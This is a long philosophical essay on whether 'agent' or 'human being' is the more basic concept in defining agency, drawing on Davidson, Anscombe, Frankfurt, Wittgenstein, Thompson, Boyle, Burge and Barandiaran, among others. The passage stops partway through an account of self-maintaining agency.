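# Which Concept Comes First in Defining Agency, the Agent or the Human Being?

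## What the question asks, and four meanings of "more basic"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Human beings are the agents people know best, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that. Some take the agent-first view, defining agency in general terms and counting human beings as one kind of agent. Others take the human-first view that nobody can say or grasp what an agent is without the human case, and that other things qualify only to the extent that they resemble human beings. Still others deny that we should start with either concept. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and undergoing it, but psychologists, legal theorists and computer scientists use the same words and meet the same difficulty.

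Four cases show the difference between being an agent and being human. An ant carrying a crumb to its nest, a company signing a contract and a chess program moving its bishop all do something, or seem to, but none of them is human. A human being in a coma does nothing.

Not everyone accepts every case, but the ant has the widest support. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the point with a spider. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give a simpler example, the larva of a sponge. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the same current might follow much the same path.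 For Chai and Railton, the difference is that the best explanation of the larva's path has to mention how the larva uses outside input and its own resources to get something done.

Whether a company is an agent is more contentious. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that a corporation owns property and enters contracts in its own name. The philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to deal with its surroundings on the basis of both. Firms, courts and states can meet that definition. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie also sets out, replies that actions always originate in the members and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. On his view, when a director signs a contract for a company,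 the company signs it only figuratively.

The chess program AlphaZero reached championship level by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and Chai and Railton attribute agency to it in the game. They contrast it with image-labelling programs, which people do not usually count as agents because they only label. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues that requires an agent to maintain itself by its own metabolism. This requirement includes bacteria but excludes AlphaZero.

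### Agent, human being, person

"Agent" has a wide range of meanings in ordinary use. In the widest sense, agency is nearly everywhere, since any two things in a causal relationship act on each other, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions, which are things done on purpose or for a reason. This is the core of what they call the standard conception of action. The behaviour of ants and larvae falls between the two. Chai and Railton decline to set a single cutoff for agency. They list seven capacities that a thing may have in varying degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. The phrase "a thing that acts" is neutral between these proposals, and what else acting requires is part of the dispute.

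A human being is a member of the biological species *Homo sapiens*, whether or not it can act. A person is a being with the standing or the capacities that people usually ascribe to adult humans, such as self-awareness, responsibility and rights. A being can have the standing without the capacities. Legal personhood, as Fourie explains it, is a status, the ability to bear rights and duties. Newborns and people in non-responsive states have it, though they may lack legal agency, the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by what they do. Frankfurt instead defines persons by a capacity. They have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants to be rid of the wish to smoke, while other agents simply want things. The philosopher Charles Taylor built on Frankfurt and treated the line between persons and other agents as essentially the line between human and non-human agents.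 But Frankfurt's test does not mention species, and a newborn presumably fails it.

So no two of the three terms apply to exactly the same things. The ant is an agent but neither a human being nor a person. The patient in the coma is a human being, and in law a person, but not at present an agent. If the coma is brief, the patient may plausibly keep a capacity to act that the injury only blocks, but this is not plausible if the brain areas that control action are permanently destroyed. The company is a person in law but not a human being. The newborn is a human being but, by Frankfurt's test, not yet a person.

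These mismatches rule out two easy answers. Taken literally, "human beings are one kind of agent" is false of the patient, so defenders of the agent-first view must mean something weaker, for instance that human beings belong to a species whose healthy adults act. "An agent is a human being who acts" leaves out the ant, so defenders of the human-first view must also include things that resemble human agents and specify which resemblances count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alfred Mele's remark that a human agent is simply a human being who acts. This remark avoids both problems because it uses both concepts without deriving either from the other.

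A definition can also pick out only humans without mentioning them. Donald Davidson, a founder of modern philosophy of action, held that only humans have the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires, because having them requires language. If he was right, all intentional agents on Earth are human. But a definition based on his view would refer to language rather than to *Homo sapiens*, so a Martian who could talk would satisfy it.

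### Four senses of priority

Aristotle, in *Categories*, listed five senses in which one thing can be "prior" to another, and some of them would settle the question too easily. If "prior" means "older" and ants count as agents, then agents come first, because ants existed long before people. Aristotle also mentions a sense in which the better and more honourable thing comes first, and calls it perhaps the most far-fetched. Even if human beings matter more than ants or companies, that has no bearing on how to define "agent". Four other meanings of "A is more basic than B" are relevant to the dispute.

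In the most familiar sense, A is more basic than B if the definition of B uses A and the definition of A does not use B. Aristotle's example in the *Metaphysics* is "musical" and "musical man". The definition of the whole phrase needs the part, although musicalness cannot exist unless somebody is musical. "Agent" is prior to "human agent" in the same way, and nobody disputes this. People do dispute whether a full definition of "agent" on its own would have to mention human beings. A biologist can mark out the human species by descent and anatomy without mentioning action, so it could turn out that neither concept enters the definition of the other. Definitions can also sometimes run in both directions. Using Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, a physicist can define force by mass and acceleration, or mass by force and acceleration, and the equation gives no reason to prefer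 either definition.

"More basic" can also mean that people learn or grasp A before B. In the *Posterior Analytics* (in a passage reproduced by the Logic Museum), Aristotle distinguishes what is prior in the order of being from what is prior to man, and says that objects nearer to the senses come first for us. The *Metaphysics* similarly puts universals first in definition and individuals first in perception. On this picture, a child first encounters individuals, such as its mother and brother, and only later arrives at the universal "agent". Whether infants actually learn this way is a question for experiment. A stronger claim is that people *could* not grasp B except by way of A. The two claims are easy to confuse, but evidence about the ages at which children pass tests bears directly only on the claim about which is learned first.

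Priority in explanation means that facts about A explain facts about B and not the other way round. In Aristotle's example from the *Categories*, a man exists if and only if the statement that he exists is true, but his existence makes the statement true and not the reverse. Peacocke (2020) offers a sharper test in *What is involved in the primacy of metaphysics?*, on which A is explanatorily prior to B when the correct account of what makes B the thing it is mentions A, but the correct account of A does not mention B. This is close to priority in definition, except that it concerns the things themselves and not the words for them.

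A theory can fail because it gets priority wrong. Davis (2009), in *Priority Objections*, discusses this charge against theories that explain the meanings of words by the ideas speakers express with them. Critics object that ideas are not conceptually, ontologically or epistemologically prior to word meanings (roughly, not first in definition, existence or knowledge), so the explanation is ad hoc, regressive or circular. A philosopher who explains agency in terms of human beings, and then says that what matters about human beings is that they act, invites the same objection.

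The remaining meaning, length, comes from computer science. The description length of something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a chosen language, that specifies it. A string of a million zeros would fill a book, but a program of a few hundred bits, "print 0 a million times", produces it. If you flip a coin a million times and write down the results as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program that produces the string will be much shorter than one that contains all of it, which takes about a million bits. This is because there are few short programs. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings of this length, but fewer than 2<sup>999,980</sup> programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than the string, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million allows a saving of more than 20 bits. To compare the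 two concepts in this way, one would measure the shortest program that sorts agents from everything else and the shortest that sorts human beings from everything else, though the answer can depend on the programming language. The length of the *word* for a concept doesn't matter. Something with a short description can also be hard to learn. For example, a short program prints the first million digits of pi, even though they look like noise.

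### Water, H2O and reduction

Water shows that these orders can differ. People drank it and had a word for it for thousands of years before chemists worked out its composition, so "water" comes before "H2O" in the order of learning. H2O comes first in the order of explanation, because the shape of the molecules and the forces between them explain why ice floats and why salt dissolves. The order of definition is less clear. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, which Chemistry World's *Obvious answers with complex interpretations* describes as identical to ours except that the liquid that looks, smells and serves like water there has a different composition. Putnam judged that this liquid is not water. If he is correct, composition fixes what "water" applies to, even for speakers who have never heard of hydrogen. Someone who thinks the word applies to whatever looks and serves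 like water will disagree, and will put those familiar features first in the definition as well.

An agent-first theorist can use this comparison to suggest that people may learn what agents are from their parents and friends, as they learn what water is from rivers and cups, and find out later what agency consists in. The human case would then come first in learning but would not be part of the definition. However, the comparison helps only if agency, like water, has an underlying nature that inquiry can discover. If it doesn't, nothing corresponds to H2O, and a definition may have to rely on the familiar human examples alone.

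The claim that water *is* H2O is stronger than the claim that H2O is more basic, because it offers a reduction, in which one notion is defined or explained wholly by means of others and so need not be a starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, if x reduces to y, then y is more basic, but y may be more basic without x reducing to it. One can hold, for example, that states of the nervous system are more fundamental than pain and still deny that pain reduces to them. J. J. C. Smart described reduction in terms of existence, holding that x reduces to y only if x is nothing "over and above" y. Ernest Nagel described it as a relation between theories. On his account, one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's assumptions together with bridge principles that link the two vocabularies, such as one that connects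 heat with the motion of molecules.

This is puzzling because identity has no direction. If water is H2O, then H2O is water, yet chemists explain water by H2O and never the reverse. In *From Water to H2O*, van Riel (2008) answers that reduction involves expressions, concepts, properties, and events or states of affairs, rather than just two bare things. One property can therefore figure in a reduction under two concepts, and the direction can come from the concepts. This answer suits the present question, which is about concepts.

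In most reductions, the thing reduced is still real. If thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. By contrast, chemists stopped believing in phlogiston when they replaced it with oxygen. A successful reduction of agency would therefore not show that there are no agents. It might not show that "human being" is the more basic concept either. Many philosophers reduce an agent's part in an action to the causal role of desires, beliefs and intentions, without using the concept "human being". Their opponents hold that an agent's power to cause things is irreducible. Both camps can accept that "agent" is more basic than "human agent", but they disagree over whether anything is more basic than "agent".

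Separating the four meanings resolves some of the disagreement. If a human-first theorist claims only that children understand people before they understand agents in general, that is compatible with defining agency in general terms. The two views conflict when the theorist adds that the concept of agency continues to refer to humans, so that calling an ant an agent always involves a comparison with human beings. Other philosophers begin with persons, some deny that "agent" names one kind of thing, and some make agency depend on an observer's description. The best-known version of this last view is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what a thing will do by ascribing to it beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them. The table shows which answer each position commits its holders to; "open" means that they can accept either.

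| Position | Definition | Order of learning | Explanation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-first | Agent | Open | Agent | Agent, if the general definition is short |
| Human-first | Human being | Human being | Human being, in stronger versions | Open |
| Persons are basic | Person | Person | Person | Open |
| "Agent" names no one thing | No single answer | Open | Varies with the kind of agent | Open |
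| Agency depends on a description | The observer's way of predicting | Open | Success in prediction | Open |

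## The case for starting from human beings

The human-first view has no single classic statement. Its defenders draw on arguments that philosophers mostly developed for other purposes, about intention, belief, sensation, self-knowledge and reason. It is often unclear whether these arguments concern human beings as such or only a capacity, such as speech, that adult humans have and something else might have too.

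### Intention under a description

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) did the most to shape the standard conception of action. Davidson opens by asking which events in a person's life are things he does and which merely happen to him. He answers that a person is the agent of an event if it has at least one true description under which he did it intentionally.

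Davidson explains the phrase "under a description" with three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, a man spills his coffee on purpose. In the second, he empties his cup on purpose but thinks it contains tea. He does not intentionally spill the coffee, but he does intentionally spill what is in the cup, and these are the same event, so he is still its agent. In the third, somebody jogs his arm and the coffee spills. He did not spill it intentionally under any description, so he is not the agent. Davidson treats Hamlet like the man in the second case. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain and does not intentionally kill Polonius, but the man is Polonius, so killing Polonius is something Hamlet does.

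Whether someone acted intentionally therefore depends on how we describe the event, but whether he acted at all does not, because the definition requires only that some suitable description exists. Formally, an event *e* is an action of *a* if and only if there is a description *D* of *e* such that *a* did *e* intentionally under *D*. If you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you know nothing about, Anscombe and Davidson count one action with two descriptions, while Alvin Goldman counts two actions, the first of which "generates" the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intentional action is the more fundamental notion on either view. Alerting the burglar is something you do only because you turned on the light intentionally.

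For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm, working a pump, filling the tank of a house with water he knows is contaminated, and poisoning the people inside. Each description answers "Why?" asked about the one before. If the pump is also making a clicking noise, and the man says he hadn't noticed when someone asks why he is making it, he has rejected the question and is not making the noise intentionally.

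Adults became the model case of agency partly because they can say what they think they are doing. A man who spills coffee thinking it is tea differs from a man who means to spill coffee in what he takes himself to be doing, and the easiest way to find that out is to ask. Anscombe and the early Davidson also identified acting intentionally with acting for a reason. Such a reason can be set out as a short argument with one premise for the goal and another for the means, and adults can usually state both. David Velleman set a higher standard in 1992. He wanted an account of human action "par excellence", and argued that an agent can disown any desire that moves her, so a theory on which desires and beliefs cause actions describes, at best, defective actions. Mele replied that an agent who disowns her motive still takes part in what she does, though in a defective way, and that explaining agency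 is a different task from explaining its most refined human forms.

A human-first theorist can argue that being an agent means doing something intentionally under some description, which requires some conception of what one is doing. Adult human beings are the only creatures whose conceptions we can establish with any confidence, because they can tell us. On this argument, we therefore understand what an agent is from the human case, and apply the word to other things to the extent that they resemble adult humans.

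The last step is weak because where the evidence is best does not determine what the concept contains, and the definition itself does not mention human beings. Davidson added a causal theory, on which an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way, and anything with that organisation would qualify. The definition also seems to exclude creatures that act without beliefs or intentions, such as Frankfurt's spider. Its defenders can deny that these creatures are agents, which is hard to believe, or say that they were describing only intentional agency, one kind among several, which again makes "agent" the wider concept.

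In *Intention*, Anscombe allows that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it cannot express one. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency*, a Cambridge thesis, develops her theory to cover animals. It starts from the structure of action rather than mental states, and treats what animals do as processes in which one phase serves another. The cat crouches to get close and gets close to pounce, much as a man moves his arm to pump water.

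### Belief and speech

Davidson would not have accepted the cat. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that creatures without language have no beliefs at all. Together with the standard conception, the argument runs as follows:

1. Acting intentionally requires beliefs.
2. Having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be false.
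3. Only a creature that communicates in a language has the concept of belief.
4. So only creatures with a language act intentionally.

Davidson uses surprise to support the claim that believers need the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. If he is surprised in Davidson's sense, he notices that his earlier belief was false, as well as changing his mind. He can notice this only if he has the idea of a belief that may be true or false. Davidson thought this idea comes from communication. When two speakers respond to the same object and to each other, each can find that the other has got it wrong, and so both learn to distinguish how things seem from how they are. In "Rational Animals" he admits he does not know how to show that communication is the only way to learn this distinction.

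Davidson also discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs toward an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog barks up the oak, and anyone watching would say it thinks the cat is up there. Davidson asks what exactly the dog thinks. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? He argues that thinking of something as a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn, and nothing in the dog's behaviour shows that it has these beliefs.

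However, this might show only that English sentences describe the dog's thoughts badly, not that the dog has none. The argument also gives too little support for the step from the fact that beliefs can be false to the claim that a believer must know that they can be. If the dog finds no scent at the oak and tries the maple, it has corrected a mistake, and it is unclear why it must also have had a thought *about* a mistake. Infants make the argument harder to defend, because a child learning its first word has to pick out what the adult is naming, and it reaches for toys and searches for them before it can name any. Davidson can insist that all this is habit and discrimination without thought, but then he must explain how thinking starts. In a later essay, "The Emergence of Thought", he conceded that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between such behavior and thought.

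Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff hold that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to animals whenever doing so best explains what they do. This test won't settle every case. Kim Sterelny has argued that a simple drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would. Some animals may therefore lack beliefs, as Davidson thought, but for reasons unrelated to speech.

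Even if every step were sound, the argument would favour speakers, not human beings as such. Davidson's account of interpretation is more useful to the human-first theorist. He argued that to work out what a stranger believes from what she says, an interpreter has to assume that most of her beliefs are true and coherent by the interpreter's own standards. Everyone who ascribes beliefs therefore uses their own mind as the standard, and our minds are human. But this is a claim about how we recognise believers, and a Martian interpreter would likewise use a Martian mind as the standard.

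### Whatever behaves like a human being

In section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, can we say that it has sensations, that it sees or is blind, that it is conscious or unconscious. His point is about where such words make sense, not a hypothesis about which things have sensations. A stone, for example, is the wrong sort of thing to be either blind or sighted. In the next section an imagined critic objects that a pot in a fairy tale can see and hear. Wittgenstein agrees, and adds that it can also talk. We understand the claim that the pot sees because the storyteller gives it human behaviour. A few sections later he writes that we cannot make sense of a stone being in pain, but that the difficulty disappears at once when we look at a wriggling fly.

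Section 281 does not mention acting, but extending it to the concept of an agent is natural enough. "Trying", "hesitating" and "doing it on purpose" belong with "seeing" and "wanting", and we teach children all these words by applying them to people. If the words for sensation apply first to human beings and then to whatever behaves like them, the words for action presumably do too. Wittgenstein says much the same about thinking in section 360, where he adds that we also say of dolls and spirits that they think.

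In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Max Bennett and Peter Hacker used section 281 against scientists who write that the brain decides or believes things. They argue that the person decides, and that it makes no sense to say the brain does, because a brain does not behave like a human being. They call this error the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what belongs only to the whole. For agency, this means that when a woman raises her arm, the agent is the woman and not her motor cortex. That result is useful, but it does not distinguish human beings from ants, which are also whole animals. When an ant carries a crumb, the agent is the ant and not its nervous system. Hacker himself did not take a human-first view of agency. In *Human Nature* (2007), he discusses inanimate agents first and works up to human action.

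The phrase "behaves like" creates a dilemma for the argument. A shop dummy resembles a person more closely than a fly does, but we count the fly as an agent and not the dummy. The fly must resemble us in other ways, perhaps in pulling away from harm and struggling when caught. If we can list these ways, we can define an agent by them, and the definition no longer needs to mention human beings. If we cannot list them, we cannot use "behaves like a human being" to decide whether a bacterium or a company is an agent.

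A follower of Wittgenstein can accept that there is no list. People learn many words from examples and apply them to new cases without a rule, and we should expect them to disagree about borderline cases, as they do about companies. This defence is coherent, but it explains how we learn and use the word. It gives no reason to think that a general description fitting the examples couldn't be found later. Chai and Railton's seven capacities are one attempt at such a description.

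### Knowing one's own kind from the inside

Wittgenstein's remark begins with how other people behave, whereas Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, begins with what each of us knows about ourselves. He aims to defend an ethical theory on which a person's will can be sound or defective by the standards of the species, in roughly the way eyes can. Critics object that this turns ethics into biology. Thompson answers that the concept "human", as human beings apply it to themselves, is not biological and does not come from observation.

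Thompson first describes a concept that does come from observation. A jellyfish expert finds an unknown species on a distant reef and names it the umbrella jelly. She writes that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs, which develop into polyps and then into adults. Her sentences describe what Thompson calls a life form, the way in which creatures of this kind live. They are not statistics, since 144 is probably not the average number of tentacles and almost none of the eggs survive. Descriptions of individual organisms depend in turn on their life form. A dragonfly's wings are wings even if a predator eats the insect before it flies. Nor does the physical process alone determine what an organism is doing. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces, but when a human cell divides in a similar way, no human being reproduces.

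He argues from this that we do not get the general concept of a life form by observing organisms, because we already use it whenever we observe something as alive. The concept "I", which picks out whoever is using it, does not rest on observation either. On his view, thinking and speaking are activities of living creatures, so anyone who can think "I" can also think "the life form I bear". When a human being thinks this, it refers to the human life form. "Human" is the simple version of the same thought, and is related to "the life form I bear" as "I" is to "the thinker of this thought". A Martian could have a concept of the same type, but it would refer to the Martian life form.

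We can also know some facts about this life form without observation. In Thompson's example, he gets up from the kitchen table to put a camera away upstairs. He knows that he is taking it upstairs before he has moved far enough for anyone, including himself, to observe it. He argues that an individual can act intentionally only if its kind has the capacity to do so, just as a person can't be doing long division, whatever he writes down, unless he knows a method of calculation. He can therefore know that human beings act intentionally by reflecting on his own case. A Martian with a telescope could learn the same fact by watching people.

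Thompson does not apply any of this to the general concept of an agent, but a human-first theorist can. We know from the inside what acting is only in human beings, so our understanding of other agents must start from our understanding of ourselves.

Thompson's own examples also support a different conclusion. According to Thompson, the expert can tell whether an umbrella jelly is moving itself up through the water or being carried by a current because she knows how the bell of this species contracts. She compares the animal with other umbrella jellies, not with people. If every description of what an organism does depends on its life form, then the ant's carrying depends on how ants live, and the human life form comes first only for human beings. The thought "the life form I bear" also contains the general concept "life form". Thompson would reply that "human" is a simple concept that only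 picks out the same thing as "the life form I bear", but he reaches that simple concept through the general one.

Other philosophers reject parts of the argument itself. *When is a concept a priori?* (2024) claims that Thompson's argument about the concept "human" is unsound. One obvious objection is that people ordinarily call fossils and strangers human because of what they see. Thompson accepts that we need observation to know that the other people in a room share our life form, but he denies that the concept itself comes from observation. *Species natures* grants that we presuppose life forms whenever we describe organisms, but takes the projectivist view that, roughly, life forms come from how we describe organisms and not from the organisms themselves. It also cites psychological work on "folk essentialism", the tendency to credit each species with a hidden nature. On the projectivist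 view, Thompson's account may correctly describe how people think of living things without being true of the living things themselves.

### Reason, and what matters to an agent

An agent-first theorist will probably say that a dog and a woman share a core of agency, since both perceive, want things and move to get them, and that the woman can also reason. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, argues against this kind of view, which he calls additive. An additive theory first explains perceiving and desiring without reference to reflecting on reasons, then adds rational thought as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. Frankfurt's account of persons, if read as an extension of the standard theory, is also additive, with desires about desires as the added layer.

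Boyle raises two difficulties, which he compares to old problems for Descartes's separation of mind and body. The first is how the two layers interact. Suppose that a hiker's thirst is the same state as a dog's, a push toward water. Her reason could then register the push, resist it or let it through. But when she drinks because she is thirsty, her thirst seems to give her a reason to drink, and it is hard to see how a mere push could do that. The second difficulty is unity. If the hiker's reason only supervises an animal's perceptions and wants, it is related to them as a rider is to a horse. A rider who notices that her horse is thirsty does not therefore say "I am thirsty." Boyle concludes that reason transforms the capacities we share with animals, so that perceiving and wanting are different in a rational creature from the start, with no unchanged animal core underneath.

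In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward extends the criticism to research that explains minds through the body's skilled dealings with its surroundings. He thinks much of this work also tends to treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of those skills.

In *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, the speaker argued the opposing case, that animals without reason perceive either in precisely the sense we do or not at all. Hardly anyone would deny that a hawk sees the mouse. The same reasoning applies to action, since it is hard to say in what sense a dog fetching a stick acts if not in the sense people do.

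A defender of Boyle can reply by comparing agency with colour. Red and blue are both colours in the same sense, but nobody can make red by taking colour in general and adding an ingredient. Similarly, dogs and people may both be agents although human agency is not canine agency with something added. I think this reply succeeds, but it considerably weakens the human-first position. If "agent" is like "colour", it is a general concept, and human beings are one kind of agent. Boyle's argument then counts against one way of building up the human case from the general one, but it gives no reason to define the general concept by the human case.

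Charles Taylor objected to an account of agency on which all agents process information in pursuit of goals and human beings do it exceptionally well. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes his description of this view, which locates human superiority in "strategic power", the ability to represent possibilities clearly and to calculate their value, probability and cost. Taylor thought this view leaves out what is central. In *The concept of a person* (1985), he describes a person as a being with its own point of view, who can be addressed and can reply. For him, things matter to all agents, but some things matter only to persons. To feel shame, for example, someone must care how she measures up to certain standards, and getting better at planning for food or safety would not give her that concern.

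Dai uses the contrast to ask whether AI systems can be ethical agents. She finds that many AI systems immediately qualify as agents under the definition List developed with Philip Pettit. If strategic power is also what makes an agent human-like, a system becomes more human-like as its computations become more complex. On the rival view, which she draws from Taylor, an agent's decisions must come from its own desires, and she concludes that AI systems are not agents.

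A defender of the information-processing view can reply that a creature to which things matter is just a creature with goals that organise what it notices and does. Taylor would say that a machine's goals are really those of the people who use it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether having a goal of one's own requires more than the right organisation, and Taylor's examples do not show which side is right. Even if Taylor is right, his objection does not put human beings first in the definition of "agent", because things matter to animals too and he counts them as agents. Only his concept of a person is modelled on human beings.

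### Which kind of priority the arguments support

Of the four meanings of "more basic", "learned first" has the most support. Wittgenstein gives a reason to think we learn the words for action by applying them to other people, and Thompson gives a reason to think we first know action in our own case. Both arguments may also suggest that *we* could not have acquired the concept any other way. But Thompson's Martians would start from Martians, so the arguments give priority to one's own kind, not to *Homo sapiens* in particular.

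The standard conception supports defining action in terms of intentional action. Davidson's argument from language, if it worked, would make speech necessary for both. Neither requires the definition of an agent to mention human beings. To establish that requirement, someone would have to show that we can say how other agents resemble us only by pointing at ourselves, and section 281 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* does not show this.

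Boyle and Taylor are concerned with explanation. If they are right, a general account of perceiving, wanting and planning will not explain what adult human beings do, which is a serious problem for an agent-first theorist who hoped it would. But that would not show that facts about human beings explain agency elsewhere. They do not explain, for example, why an ant carries a crumb.

None of the arguments is relevant to description length. The phrase "the life form I bear" is short because the speaker's own life form determines what it refers to. A program that had to sort human beings from everything else would have no speaker to rely on.

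## The case for starting from agents in general

A spider cannot talk, give its reasons or reflect on its own kind, so the arguments for starting from human beings hardly apply to it. Yet it is the best-known example of an agent in Frankfurt's *The problem of action* (1978), which tries to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. In the version that Steward (2022) gives in *Animal Agency*, a spider walks across the ground, and then a child ties strings to its legs and pulls them so that the legs move in exactly the same way. The spider moves its legs in the first case, but the child moves them in the second. Frankfurt thought the same difference separates a person who raises her arm from a person whose arm somebody else lifts.

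The walking spider, unlike the puppet, has what Frankfurt calls guidance. He calls a movement purposive if its course adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise throw it off. A purposive movement is an action only if the creature itself guides it. When the light fades, the widening of a person's pupils is purposive, but it isn't her action because a mechanism inside her widens them. A creature can guide a movement without intervening. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may leave the controls alone, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to step in.

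Frankfurt's guidance account competes with Davidson's causal theory, on which actions are movements with the right mental causes. Davidson himself saw a difficulty for his theory in the case of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he hasn't let go on purpose, or done anything at all. Causal theorists reply that the states must cause the movement in the right way, but they have struggled to say which way that is. For Frankfurt, whether the climber acts depends on what happens during the movement rather than before it, and he doesn't act because he isn't guiding his hand as it slips.

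### Wider or prior

The spider example shows that "agent" applies more widely than "human agent", but not that "agent" comes first in definition. From 1889 to 1960, a metre was defined as the length marked on a metal bar near Paris. Many other things were a metre long, but the definition of "a metre long" still mentioned the bar. "Agent" might likewise be defined by reference to human beings, and apply to spiders because they match human beings in the right respect.

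Frankfurt did claim more than width. He warned against a parochial bias in definitions of agency, and suggested that human action is only a special case of something much broader. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The contrast between acting and undergoing is the same in spiders as in people.
2. Spiders do not have the intentions and reasons that philosophers use to explain the contrast in people.
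3. An account of the contrast can use only concepts that apply wherever the contrast exists.
4. So intentions and reasons do not belong in a general account of agency.

He allowed that human beings might meet the general conditions by means of states that no other creature has.

The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* dispute the second step because spiders may have intentions. There is some evidence for this. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward describes a *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, which Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched in the rainforest of north-eastern Australia. It tried several ways of luring its prey from the centre of a web, and all failed. It then disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat the other spider. If the *Portia* intended to do this, spiders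 are no counterexample to the claim that agents must have intentions. But this does not help the human-first theorist, because intention would then not be peculiar to human beings either.

The human-first theorist would do better to accept the conclusion but deny that it shows the concept of an agent comes first. The argument removes intentions and reasons from the general account but leaves resemblance to us, since a spider can resemble a person without having reasons, just as a plank can match the bar without being metal. To rule out an account based on resemblance, an agent-first theorist has to state the conditions for guidance by a whole creature without mentioning human beings, and Frankfurt admitted that the general conditions were unclear.

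The thesis *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* argues for priority differently, from what human action presupposes. Philosophers such as Velleman add reflective capacities to the causal theory to explain how the agent, and not just her desires, takes part in what she does. The thesis argues that this works only if the theory already explains how a creature starts and controls its own movements. A woman who decides to leave the room needs the power to move to carry out her decision, whereas a spider can walk without deliberating. This argument is about priority in explanation, and it depends on the assumption that the power to move is the same in the woman and the spider, which Boyle denies.

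### The behaviour of the whole organism

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, gives a general account of agency that extends to single-celled organisms. On his view, behaviour counts as primitive agency when the whole organism produces it, in a coordinated way, through capacities central to the individual. Primitive agency requires neither perception nor thought. A paramecium, for example, acts when it swims by beating the fine hairs (cilia) that cover its single cell, but its digestion is not an action because a subsystem alone produces it.

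The "natural norms" in Burge's title are standards of doing well or badly that follow from what a capacity is for. A spider that lunges and misses has failed, even though it holds itself to no standard and nobody is watching. Burge needs such norms because agency involves success and failure, and he wants to explain both without appealing to anyone's judgment.

Burge separates action from mere function by requiring that the organism as a whole be responsible. Natural selection has shaped the heart to pump blood, but pumping blood is not something the heart's owner does. It is fairly clear what might make a capacity central in an animal with a nervous system, but much less clear in a bacterium, which has neither a nervous system nor a nucleus. If everything the cell does counts as behaviour of the whole, the requirement no longer excludes anything.

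The philosopher Fermín Fulda thinks people find bacteria puzzling because they assume that agency requires cognition. That assumption leaves them to choose between calling bacteria mere automata and crediting them with full-blown minds. But bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata, and they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have. Fulda proposes that an agent is something that can respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers its surroundings offer it, and that this requires no cognition.

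### Self-maintenance

The most detailed general definition comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complain that earlier definitions in computer science and robotics rely on undefined terms. Pattie Maes, for example, defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment, without explaining what it is to try or to have a goal. Their own definition starts from a description they expect nobody to reject, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They take three conditions from this description and ask what kind of organisation could meet them.

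An agent must be an individual. An office worker may treat a desk, a lamp and a computer as one system, the workplace, but they form a unit only because she finds it convenient to group them. If every individual needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end. Agents must therefore set their own boundaries. A living cell does this by continually producing the membrane that encloses it.

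It must also be the source of its activity, which is harder to define than it looks. One proposal is that the agent supplies the energy. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements, and gliding is surely something it does. Another is to measure statistically whether changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it differ in this respect only for a split second, and gravity does the rest in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, modulation, which they write as follows:

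- dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)
- dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)
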